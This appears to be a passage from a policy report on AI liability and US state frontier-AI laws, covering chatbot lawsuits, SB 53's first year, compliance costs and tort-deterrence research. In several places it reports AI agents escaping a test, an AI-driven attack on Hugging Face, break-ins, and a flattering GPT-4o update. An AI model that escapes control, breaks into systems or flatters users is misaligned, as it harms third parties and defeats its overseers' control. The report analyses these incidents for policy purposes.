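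If the two sides cannot agree, state laws will remain in force and California's bills will become more important. Some companies already accept that legislation is coming. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments will need to pass laws in 2027 defining the "safe frontier" for AI development. Microsoft has proposed legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards for automated AI research. AB 1 and SB 27 cover some of the same subjects, but Microsoft could support limits in principle and still oppose letting a state agency set them.

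## What legal exposure has changed in safety practice

Legislators who take up these bills in 2027 can learn from more than two years of chatbot lawsuits and a full year under SB 53. Supporters expect liability and state laws to change developers' safety practice in five main ways.

| Expected change | Exposure that should produce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More testing before release | Negligence suits; duties to assess risks under state frontier laws | A jury can treat a skipped test as careless |
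| Stronger safeguards against misuse | Negligence and product liability suits | A plaintiff can point to a specific filter, alert or age check that the developer left out |
| Better security for model weights | Negligence suits; penalties for breaking a published framework | Promises about security become binding |
| Slower or staged release | Strict liability; state powers to suspend a model | Negligence law rarely penalizes a careful company for doing too much |
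| Better records | Audit and reporting duties | Fear of lawsuits alone may have the opposite effect, because records are evidence |

Strict liability and suspension powers exist only in bills, so current state law gives developers little reason to delay a release they have prepared carefully. The federal government caused one of the clearest interruptions of 2026 when it suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 soon after its launch, as Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) describes.

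### Product changes after lawsuits

Most of the public evidence on lawsuits concerns chatbots and teenagers, because companies announce those changes to their users.

| Company | Suit | Product change | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | Megan Garcia, October 22, 2024 | Same day: crisis-line messages and stricter settings for minors | The New York Times reported on the death the next day |
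| Character Technologies | Two Texas families, December 9, 2024 | December 12: a separate model for teenagers and a promise of parental controls | Texas's attorney general announced an investigation on December 12 |
| OpenAI | The Raines, August 26, 2025 | Same day: a plan for parental controls, which started on September 29 | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry and a Senate hearing in September |
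| Character Technologies | More families, September 2025 | October 29: a ban on open-ended chats for minors | Senators had proposed a similar ban the day before |
| OpenAI | Seven suits, November 6, 2025 | January 2026: software that estimates users' ages; February: withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, took effect on January 1 |

By late 2025, lawsuits were so frequent that almost any safety change would have come soon after one. Two of the announcements came on the same day as a suit, which is too little time to design a safeguard, so the companies had presumably started the work earlier or knew that a suit and press coverage were coming.

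Character Technologies cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban on open-ended chats. It did not mention lawsuits, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, because crediting them for a safety improvement would help the plaintiffs.

Meta offers a rough comparison, since in August 2025 it faced no publicly reported suit over a chatbot death. That month Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training them not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them. Press and political pressure were apparently enough to prompt this change, but Meta was also fighting many suits over social media and had good reason to fear more.

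Customers influence these decisions too. In April 2025, before any of the death suits against it, OpenAI responded to user complaints by reversing an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and other users protested so strongly that it restored the old one within days. The Raines sued later that month. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another five months, and when it announced the model's withdrawal, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

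The lawsuits probably still contributed, because they created much of the publicity. The Raines' complaint quoted their son's conversations, and Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia both testified to the Senate three weeks after the Raines sued. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than through the money they have to pay. If so, press coverage and lawsuits shouldn't be treated as entirely separate causes.

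OpenAI's changes to its internal testing are harder to attribute to lawsuits. In August 2026, within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, until it could add stronger security controls. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). LASST did not sue over the attack until September 29, and California sued in November. OpenAI could already expect suits in August, when 15 attorneys general told it to preserve evidence, but it also had other strong reasons to fix its testing after its agents escaped from a test.

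Internal documents would be much better evidence than dates. If discovery in the San Francisco cases produces a memo in which OpenAI's lawyers warned about a launch, and the company delayed that launch after the warning, outsiders will finally be able to see liability affecting a decision.

### SB 53's first year

The largest developers had safety frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. The law can therefore explain only changes in what the frameworks contain. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes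 decisions. Because the European deadlines fell in the same period, EU rules may account for as much of the improvement as California's.

Legal duties may also have encouraged developers to separate binding promises from voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. TensorFeed, a website that covers AI, reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Separate documents make it easier to see which promises the law enforces. They also let a company put its more ambitious promises in a document it can weaken without violating SB 53, although a state could still sue over false statements about either document.

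OpenAI made the split three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI argued that the model could not act autonomously for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The law led OpenAI to defend its reading of its own rules in public, but no public penalty has followed.

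Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this kind of difficulty. It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the law's whistleblower protections.

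*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. The year's most widely discussed loss of control therefore did not have to be reported under a law meant partly to inform the state of such events. California has not yet published any figures, so nobody outside the government can tell how many other incidents developers have reported.

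The failure did produce some political pressure. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 18 executive order in which Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and auditors who work inside the companies.

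The most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and the state checking their claims. It calls the law a "critical first step" but concludes that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It leaves open some basic choices, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is also favorable, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both mainly judge the law's design. There is some evidence that developers' documents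 improved in SB 53's first year, but very little that their models became safer.

### Warnings to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the risks to its business, including legal ones. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

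Some of the warnings closely match the open questions in tort law. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic expects it could face claims over agents that delete customers' data or carry out financial transactions. The company warned that its contractual limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate", and that the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, adds that the FTC has an open inquiry into the company.

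Anthropic also told investors that more safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Liability is supposed to change this trade-off. A developer that tests for an extra month loses sales immediately, while a lawsuit over a skipped test might come years later or never.

The warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers take liability seriously, but they are poor evidence that it has changed how its engineers work. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company can be liable to investors for a materially misleading registration statement even if the mistake was innocent, so lawyers tend to list every serious risk they can think of. After reading the filing closely, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness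 to pay for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. That would cover the $10 billion judgment from the earlier example 13 times, so the threat of damages could affect Anthropic's precautions against quite large accidents. However, the company had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so after a bad year victims would compete with its computing suppliers for its money.

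### Studies of liability in other fields

No one has measured whether liability makes frontier AI safer, and the effect would be hard to measure statistically because there are only a handful of companies and they face similar legal risks. Researchers have better data in fields where a change in the law protected some defendants and not others.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), studied five states that between 2003 and 2005 capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. They tracked preventable events in hospitals, such as infections and surgical objects left inside patients, and found that patient safety gradually worsened in these states relative to others. This suggests that the threat of larger awards had been preventing some injuries.

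Other studies of medicine are less encouraging. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over care in military hospitals, but their family members can, and anyone can sue a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, compared these groups. It also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. It estimated that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do to avoid being sued therefore seems to cost money without making anyone safer.

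A study by Frakes and Anupam Jena, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), may help explain the mixed results. They found no decline in quality after states capped damages. But when states stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard of care, quality appeared to improve. This suggests that the standard a court applies may matter more than the damages it awards, and it supports judging frontier developers by what is reasonable rather than by what their competitors do.

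The medical findings apply best to common injuries, such as those caused by bad medical advice from a chatbot. Doctors treat the same conditions many times and usually know what good care involves, whereas frontier developers are still working out how to test their models. Doctors also have insurance that pays nearly all damages, so a developer that pays its own damages should respond more strongly to liability. These studies provide little evidence about catastrophes, which are too rare to appear in hospital records.

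In 1994 Congress protected makers of small aircraft from most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) compares protected and unprotected planes in the same year, which is possible because planes reach that age at different times. This makes it an unusually clean study of how liability affects product safety. A plane's probability of an accident fell by about 14% once its maker was protected, probably because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

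The result is a reason for concern about AI users who can prevent accidents themselves, such as a business that lets an agent run its payroll unsupervised. It provides almost no evidence about whether liability improves design, because the planes in the study were already built. It applies even less to strangers injured in an AI-assisted attack, because they have no control over the AI.

### How liability can discourage research into risks

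A developer can respond to liability by making its model safer or by avoiding evidence that the model is dangerous. Ramakrishnan thinks the second response is a serious problem. A test result can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. It can also prove that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes the developer to punitive damages as well as compensation. A record of careful testing can also help the defense, but a company's lawyers cannot know in advance which side it will help more.

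Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A free test would reveal the flaw, and a $15 million fix would prevent half of the harm. Testing is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected total cost from $10 million to $8 million. The developer's own expected cost depends on how a court would react.

| What the developer does | How the court reacts | Developer's expected cost |
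|---|---|---|
| Does not test | Excuses its ignorance | Nothing |
| Does not test | Treats the missing test as careless | $10 million |
| Tests and makes the fix | Accepts that it took reasonable care | $3 million |
| Tests and makes the fix | Punishes it for knowing about the remaining danger, doubling the damages | $13 million |

A developer would test its models if courts reliably recognized reasonable care, but it will avoid testing if it expects courts to excuse developers that didn't know about a risk or punish those that did. Ramakrishnan argues that the danger of developers avoiding tests is greater for AI than for drugs or cars, because regulators in those industries can require tests and penalize concealment. It also matters more for AI, because society depends heavily on a few developers to discover what their own models can do.

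Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve the problem. A plaintiff would no longer need the test result to prove carelessness, but could still use it to seek punitive damages and more money for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also make evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, as the comparison of hosted and published models showed.

The best evidence that companies respond this way comes from outside frontier AI. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not withhold communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers, apparently to limit its liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+, and did not announce it for months. An internal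 memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators. The Google case concerned disclosure more than research, and fear of regulators more than injury suits.

The evidence on whether fear of lawsuits discourages frontier AI developers from studying and disclosing harms is mixed. California alleges that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of the incidents in which it lost control of agents, but the company may have worried about its reputation or security as much as about lawsuits. But two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins even though it could expect suits over them. Both disclosures gave plaintiffs obvious evidence. The full effect will remain hard to measure because outsiders cannot count the studies that a company decided not to do.

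A hospital program suggests that disclosing errors need not increase liability. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study covered one hospital system and had no comparison group, so the program may not account for the whole decline. An AI developer would also find the program harder to copy, because admitting a flaw in a model may encourage thousands of people to sue, whereas a hospital that admits an error usually compensates one patient.

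Ramakrishnan identifies another perverse effect, in which liability for one disaster can encourage a developer to risk another. A developer with $20 billion in assets might expect to owe $30 billion for an accident. If it does nothing, its owners will lose their entire stake. A hasty new release might have a 50% chance of earning $20 billion and a 50% chance of causing $25 billion of further harm. The release would cost society an expected $2.5 billion, but the owners would keep $10 billion if it succeeded and be no worse off if it failed, so they would have a financial incentive to go ahead.

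### Proposed answers

One answer is to increase companies' liability for failing to investigate their products' risks. Courts already do this to some extent. In Borel v. Fibreboard (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and has a duty to test it. A plaintiff who relies on that duty still has to show what a test would have found, which is difficult when none was run.

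Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the damages a developer owes if it failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or failed to hire independent investigators. In the example above, doubling the damages for a developer that failed to test would raise the expected cost of not testing to $20 million. Testing would then be cheaper even if the developer feared a hostile jury. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could also be personally liable for having hired no independent investigators, so they would have something to lose even if the company was already bankrupt.

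Ramakrishnan also suggests penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe if it left out a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm. This would encourage developers to learn from one another. It might also make them unhappy when a rival adopts an expensive safeguard, and a few companies could quietly agree not to be the first to adopt one.

Protected reporting reduces the legal risk of analyzing what went wrong. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of errors to specialist organizations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why its agents escaped while leaving the agents' logs open to discovery. Victims would lose some useful evidence, particularly about what managers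 knew, so legislators would have to decide how far the protection should extend. If it covered every internal safety document, a developer could withhold evidence of a reckless decision by labeling it research.

Requiring developers to test for dangers is the most direct way to stop them from protecting themselves by staying ignorant, although they can still choose tests they expect to pass. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that any change in liability rules would be enough, and wants independent experts or officials to have legal power to check how thoroughly developers investigate. Illinois law will give auditors part of this power from 2028, but it does not require them to add tests the developer never considered.

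## The case that liability and state laws are too burdensome

Giving outside experts more power over testing would add to the time and money developers spend complying with the law. Trade groups, free-market think tanks and some developers argue that state laws and lawsuits are already too burdensome. Their objections range from the number of state laws to the competence of juries, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

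### What compliance costs

R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, by two free-market groups, counts more than 1,500 AI-related state bills and warns of a "patchwork of costly, confusing, contradictory AI mandates". A company that operates nationwide has to follow the strictest rule on each subject and deal with every state's officials separately.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, give some of the largest cost estimates. They project that applying Colorado's 2024 AI law nationwide could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030. They adapted their method from Young, McKennie and Hereford's *Unintended Costs* (2025), which did not measure compliance costs in Colorado but assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. From that assumption, it modeled a loss of about 40,000 jobs. The Chamber's largest figure similarly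 depends on a 1% fall in productivity. Colorado's law concerned algorithmic discrimination, so unlike the frontier laws, it applied to ordinary employers. The state's legislators replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), so the projections cannot be checked against its actual effects.

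The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, claims that preempting state AI laws would be worth $600 billion to the federal government over ten years. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) attributes $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue. It credits preemption with all of the 1.5% that AI is forecast to add to GDP by 2035, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. The other $39 billion is savings on government contracts, based on a guess that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by 20%. Applying the same assumption to the tax revenue would reduce it to about $112 billion. A separate CCIA estimate puts the total benefit at no more than $269 billion.

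Few people have estimated the cost of a frontier law specifically. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the strict 2025 version of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $400 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost only $1.1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

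In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart used language models to estimate the burden of a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. Officials' figures implied 333 hours a year for each company, while the language models' first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Rinehart calls such estimates "heroic" but suspects that official ones are too low. A language model's guess is weak evidence of what a company will spend, but official estimates can be poor too. A 2018 federal review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

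The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a nonprofit that favors stricter rules, added up the cost of extra staff, an outside evaluation and documentation under a draft of the European Union's AI Act. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion. The percentage is low partly because the investment includes buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a single training run of that size costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, in which case compliance would add roughly 2% to the cost of the run.

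Either way, the paperwork is a minor expense for a frontier developer. It may also get cheaper if AI systems come to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents, as LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects. But these estimates mostly leave out the cost of delaying a model or adding major safeguards, which could be far larger.

### How much the state laws differ

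The three frontier laws differ less than one might expect from the number of bills. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set that creates "a coherent compliance regime". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also says that a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks.

New York's amendments removed some of the differences that critics had complained about. In October 2025, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* objected that New York's bill had much higher penalties than California's law and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The amendments cut the penalties but kept the deadline, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes them as bringing New York "neatly into alignment" with California. A developer can meet both states' deadlines by meeting New York's, but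 it still has to file two reports. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that the states' provisions for accepting federal standards could reduce this duplication. Those provisions will help only once state officials have approved a federal standard.

Illinois's annual audit requirement adds to developers' costs. CCIA warned in 2025 that mandatory audits would go further than the EU's code of practice, which allows providers of general-purpose models to assess themselves.

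R Street also argues that catastrophic risks are best left to federal policymakers because they have more information and the necessary security clearances. That is a good reason for federal officials to judge whether a model could provide dangerous information about biological weapons, but a weaker objection to the states' main requirements, since checking whether a company followed its own published framework doesn't require a clearance.

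The patchwork objection is much stronger for chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws differ significantly in which products they cover and what they require. Three of the laws are in force, and nine more will take effect in 2027. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might count as a companion in one state but not in another. According to an August 2026 report described in StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns*, these inconsistencies could divert attention from safeguards against documented risks to children.

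Defenders of state laws reply that most bills fail. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that governors had signed 219 of the 1,065 AI bills in one database by August 2025, which it calls "very few". But 219 laws is a lot for a company that has to check each of them. Hayden argues more persuasively in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* that the laws enacted so far mostly express a growing consensus among Americans and are not the "dire" patchwork that the Trump administration describes.

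### Small firms and open models

A compliance cost that OpenAI would barely notice could bankrupt a startup. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that large companies can absorb the cost of testing, audits, lawyers and insurance, so heavy rules concentrate AI in a few dominant firms. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, cites an EU-funded finding that compliance makes up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The share is high because the researchers considered a small system, with compliance accounting for about €29,000 of its roughly €170,000 cost. A fixed cost like this is a good reason to exempt small firms.

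Privacy law provides some of the best evidence that regulation can hurt startups. Young and colleagues cite research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. After the law took effect, the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17% to 26% relative to the United States, and each deal raised over a third less. Another study found that the number of new mobile apps halved. However, the GDPR applies to companies of every size that handle personal data.

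The frontier laws have size thresholds, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law is meant for small developers. In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. More startups will train models with 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, but the revenue threshold should continue to exempt them from the most demanding duties.

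Some technology trade groups argue that the thresholds leave out too much, repeating Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models may be just as dangerous. CCIA makes this criticism of SB 53, and Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a similar warning from the Chamber of Progress. The criticism is reasonable, but covering smaller models would put more of the burden on small firms.

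Startups that build on other companies' models could also bear some costs indirectly. Engine, a startup advocacy group, expected the RAISE Act's audit and transparency rules to make it harder for startups to build AI products, according to S&P Global. The final act requires no audit, however, and a developer that spread $1.1 million in compliance costs over thousands of business customers would hardly need to raise its prices.

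Tort liability is a bigger threat to startups because it has no revenue threshold. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually prefer a defendant that can pay, which gives startups some protection, but a developer can pass its liability to a startup by contract. Suppose a startup builds a tutoring app on a developer's model and agrees to cover any claims against the developer. A flaw in the model harms a child, the family wins $10 million from the developer, and the developer demands the money from the startup, which goes bankrupt. SB 1047 would have restricted such contracts, but none of the three enacted frontier laws does. The ARCH Act would void them only for catastrophic harm, so it would not protect this startup.

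Developers of open models face a harder problem because they cannot monitor how people use their published weights or withdraw them later. CCIA argued that the strict version of the RAISE Act would expose these developers to lawsuits over things they did not cause or intend, and force many projects to shut down or leave New York. Hochul partly addressed this objection by removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases. CCIA also objects that SB 53 does not make clear whether a developer is still responsible for a model that others have substantially modified.

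The thresholds protect a university that publishes a modest model, but not a large company that gives away a frontier model. Such a company may earn little from the release yet face large claims, so it has an especially strong reason to withhold a model that would be useful to researchers and startups. Under negligence, a court can consider those benefits, and a publisher can defend itself by showing that it tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Under the ARCH Act, testing would not protect the publisher from liability for a foreseeable catastrophe.

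### Judges and juries

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that courts are currently a poor place to set AI safety standards. It accepts that tort law has adapted well to earlier technologies and calls suits like Garcia's "unquestionably warranted". But it says that norms for AI are still forming, that nobody agrees on the meaning of terms such as "unreasonable risk", and that judges without deep technical expertise could shape the industry in ways they did not intend. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety.

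Courts are also slow. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT before any jury had judged the model's design, so a verdict may do little for the people who use ChatGPT now.

An unclear standard can make a developer take too much care as well as too little. Suppose a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution, and its model still causes an expected $20 million of harm a year. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a jury would wrongly find it careless, it expects to pay $6 million. Another safeguard would cost $3 million and prevent only $2 million of harm, but it would impress a jury enough to cut the chance of losing to 10%. The developer would then expect to pay $1.8 million, so it would spend $3 million to save $4.2 million. Strict liability would avoid this waste, because the developer would pay for all the harm either way and the safeguard would save it only $2 million.

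One reply is that juries already decide cases about drugs and aircraft with the help of expert witnesses. The central questions in some AI cases also aren't very technical. A juror does not need to understand how a language model works to decide whether OpenAI should have acted on hundreds of messages that its software had flagged for self-harm.

State laws may also give courts clearer standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 turns abstract debates about safety into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". This overstates the law's effect, because SB 53 creates no general duty of care, though juries may be able to use the frameworks that developers publish. Safe harbors could provide more certainty, but they would defeat some victims' claims.

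The AI Frontiers article calls for clear national rules from Congress, which has not yet set them. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act too soon and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Tort law has an advantage here because a mistaken verdict binds only the parties to the case, while a mistaken statute binds the whole industry until legislators change it.

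### Private rights to sue

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, Goldberg and Hansen oppose laws that let private lawyers collect penalties for violations that injured nobody. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They accept that injured people should be able to sue under existing law, so their argument does not apply to the Raines.

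Goldberg and Hansen's main example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people seek $1,000 or more for a violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. White Castle, a fast-food chain, faced possible damages of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees without adequate disclosures. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study in which plaintiffs received an average of $506 and their lawyers $11.5 million. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets one person's share against the fees for representing a large group.

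A badly written AI law could produce even larger sums. If a chatbot failed to give a required notice to 50 million people, damages of $1,000 each would come to $50 billion, even if the omission hurt nobody. Goldberg and Hansen would leave enforcement to state officials, who can investigate first and let a company correct an honest mistake. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that 75% of the companies his office had notified of alleged violations of the state's privacy law had then complied.

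Legislators can prevent most of these abuses without abolishing private suits. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans. Under that rule, White Castle's 9,500 employees could have claimed $1,000 each, or $9.5 million in total. California's companion chatbot law requires plaintiffs to show an injury. The three frontier laws create no private right of action over safety failures.

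Relying on attorneys general would leave some deserving cases unfiled. AI Frontiers doubts that their offices have the necessary expertise. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Levine (2025) notes that governments often lack technical talent. Attorneys general also have to divide limited budgets between AI and other matters, such as consumer fraud and pollution. Civil penalties normally go to the state, not to the victims.

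As a compromise, California's law on toxic-chemical warnings lets private plaintiffs sue only if they give prosecutors 60 days' notice and prosecutors don't take up the case. Businesses still complain of opportunistic suits, so requiring plaintiffs to show an actual injury would probably do more to prevent abuse of an AI law.

### Whether AI needs special rules

Lyons argues that general law is enough because the source of a harm should not affect the remedy. An applicant rejected because of race suffers the same wrong whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. Extra penalties for using AI may lead employers to keep human decision-makers who are more biased and harder to audit. Lyons praises a Utah law that applies existing consumer protection to AI and prevents companies from blaming the software. California's section 1714.46 takes a similar approach in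 tort suits.

This is a strong argument against rules like Colorado's, because discrimination law already covers hiring and lending. It is weaker for frontier models, because existing law has known gaps. Hugging Face has no clear way to recover its losses from OpenAI, and a near miss gives nobody a negligence claim. Lyons partly allows for this, writing that if AI exposes a gap, the fault is with the law. Legislators could fill some gaps with general rules, such as a right to compensation from anyone who carelessly lets software break into another company's computers. That rule would cover a student's worm as well as an AI agent.

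A commentary in Just Security questions the assumption that the rules for other digital technologies will work for AI. Ordinary software companies do not need to test whether a new product can help someone make a biological weapon, and no general statute requires such a test. Rinehart thinks rules aimed at models miss the real danger, which is access to the materials for such weapons. Controls on those materials are important, but they would not stop a cyberattack.

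### Lost benefits

Levine argues that regulation can prevent useful inventions, such as a life-saving treatment, from ever appearing. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited. Levine's main evidence is a comparison with Europe. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the EU's seven largest, and American startups attracted 165% more venture capital in 2023. The two economies differ in many other ways, however, including their capital markets and languages. The comparison is also a poor argument against liability, since the United States built its lead while it had a famously active tort system.

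In the early 1990s, people injured by jaw implants sued DuPont and other companies that had supplied the materials, and several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that implant patenting then fell sharply relative to patenting of other medical devices. A frontier developer that sells model access to a medical startup is in a similar position to those suppliers. If the sale brings in $50,000 a year and could lead to a $10 million claim, the developer may refuse to serve medical companies. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers that had only provided materials, and legislators could similarly protect a developer whose model worked as described.

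Liability does not always reduce innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturing industries in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) and found that higher liability costs were associated with more product research, except where those costs were very high. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to invent safer products. These studies suggest that moderate liability for a developer's own mistakes would do little damage to innovation, while large claims over other companies' products could do a lot.

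### Competition with China

A separate claim is that liability and state laws will cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state laws that risked "undermining America's leadership position", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, similarly accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing costly rules on the whole country.

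There is much less evidence for this claim than for the effect on useful products. A developer that moves its headquarters abroad must still follow California's law if it keeps selling in California. The paperwork also costs too little to affect the race, given how much developers spend on computing. OpenAI itself later endorsed Illinois's audits and asked California to strengthen SB 53.

Delay is a more serious concern. If a state suspended a model for three months, or the threat of strict liability made a developer wait that long, a foreign rival would have three months to catch up. A Chinese developer with no American assets could also ignore a judgment from a California court, and people could still download its open models. A strict rule that only American companies had to obey might therefore shift some development abroad without making anyone safer.

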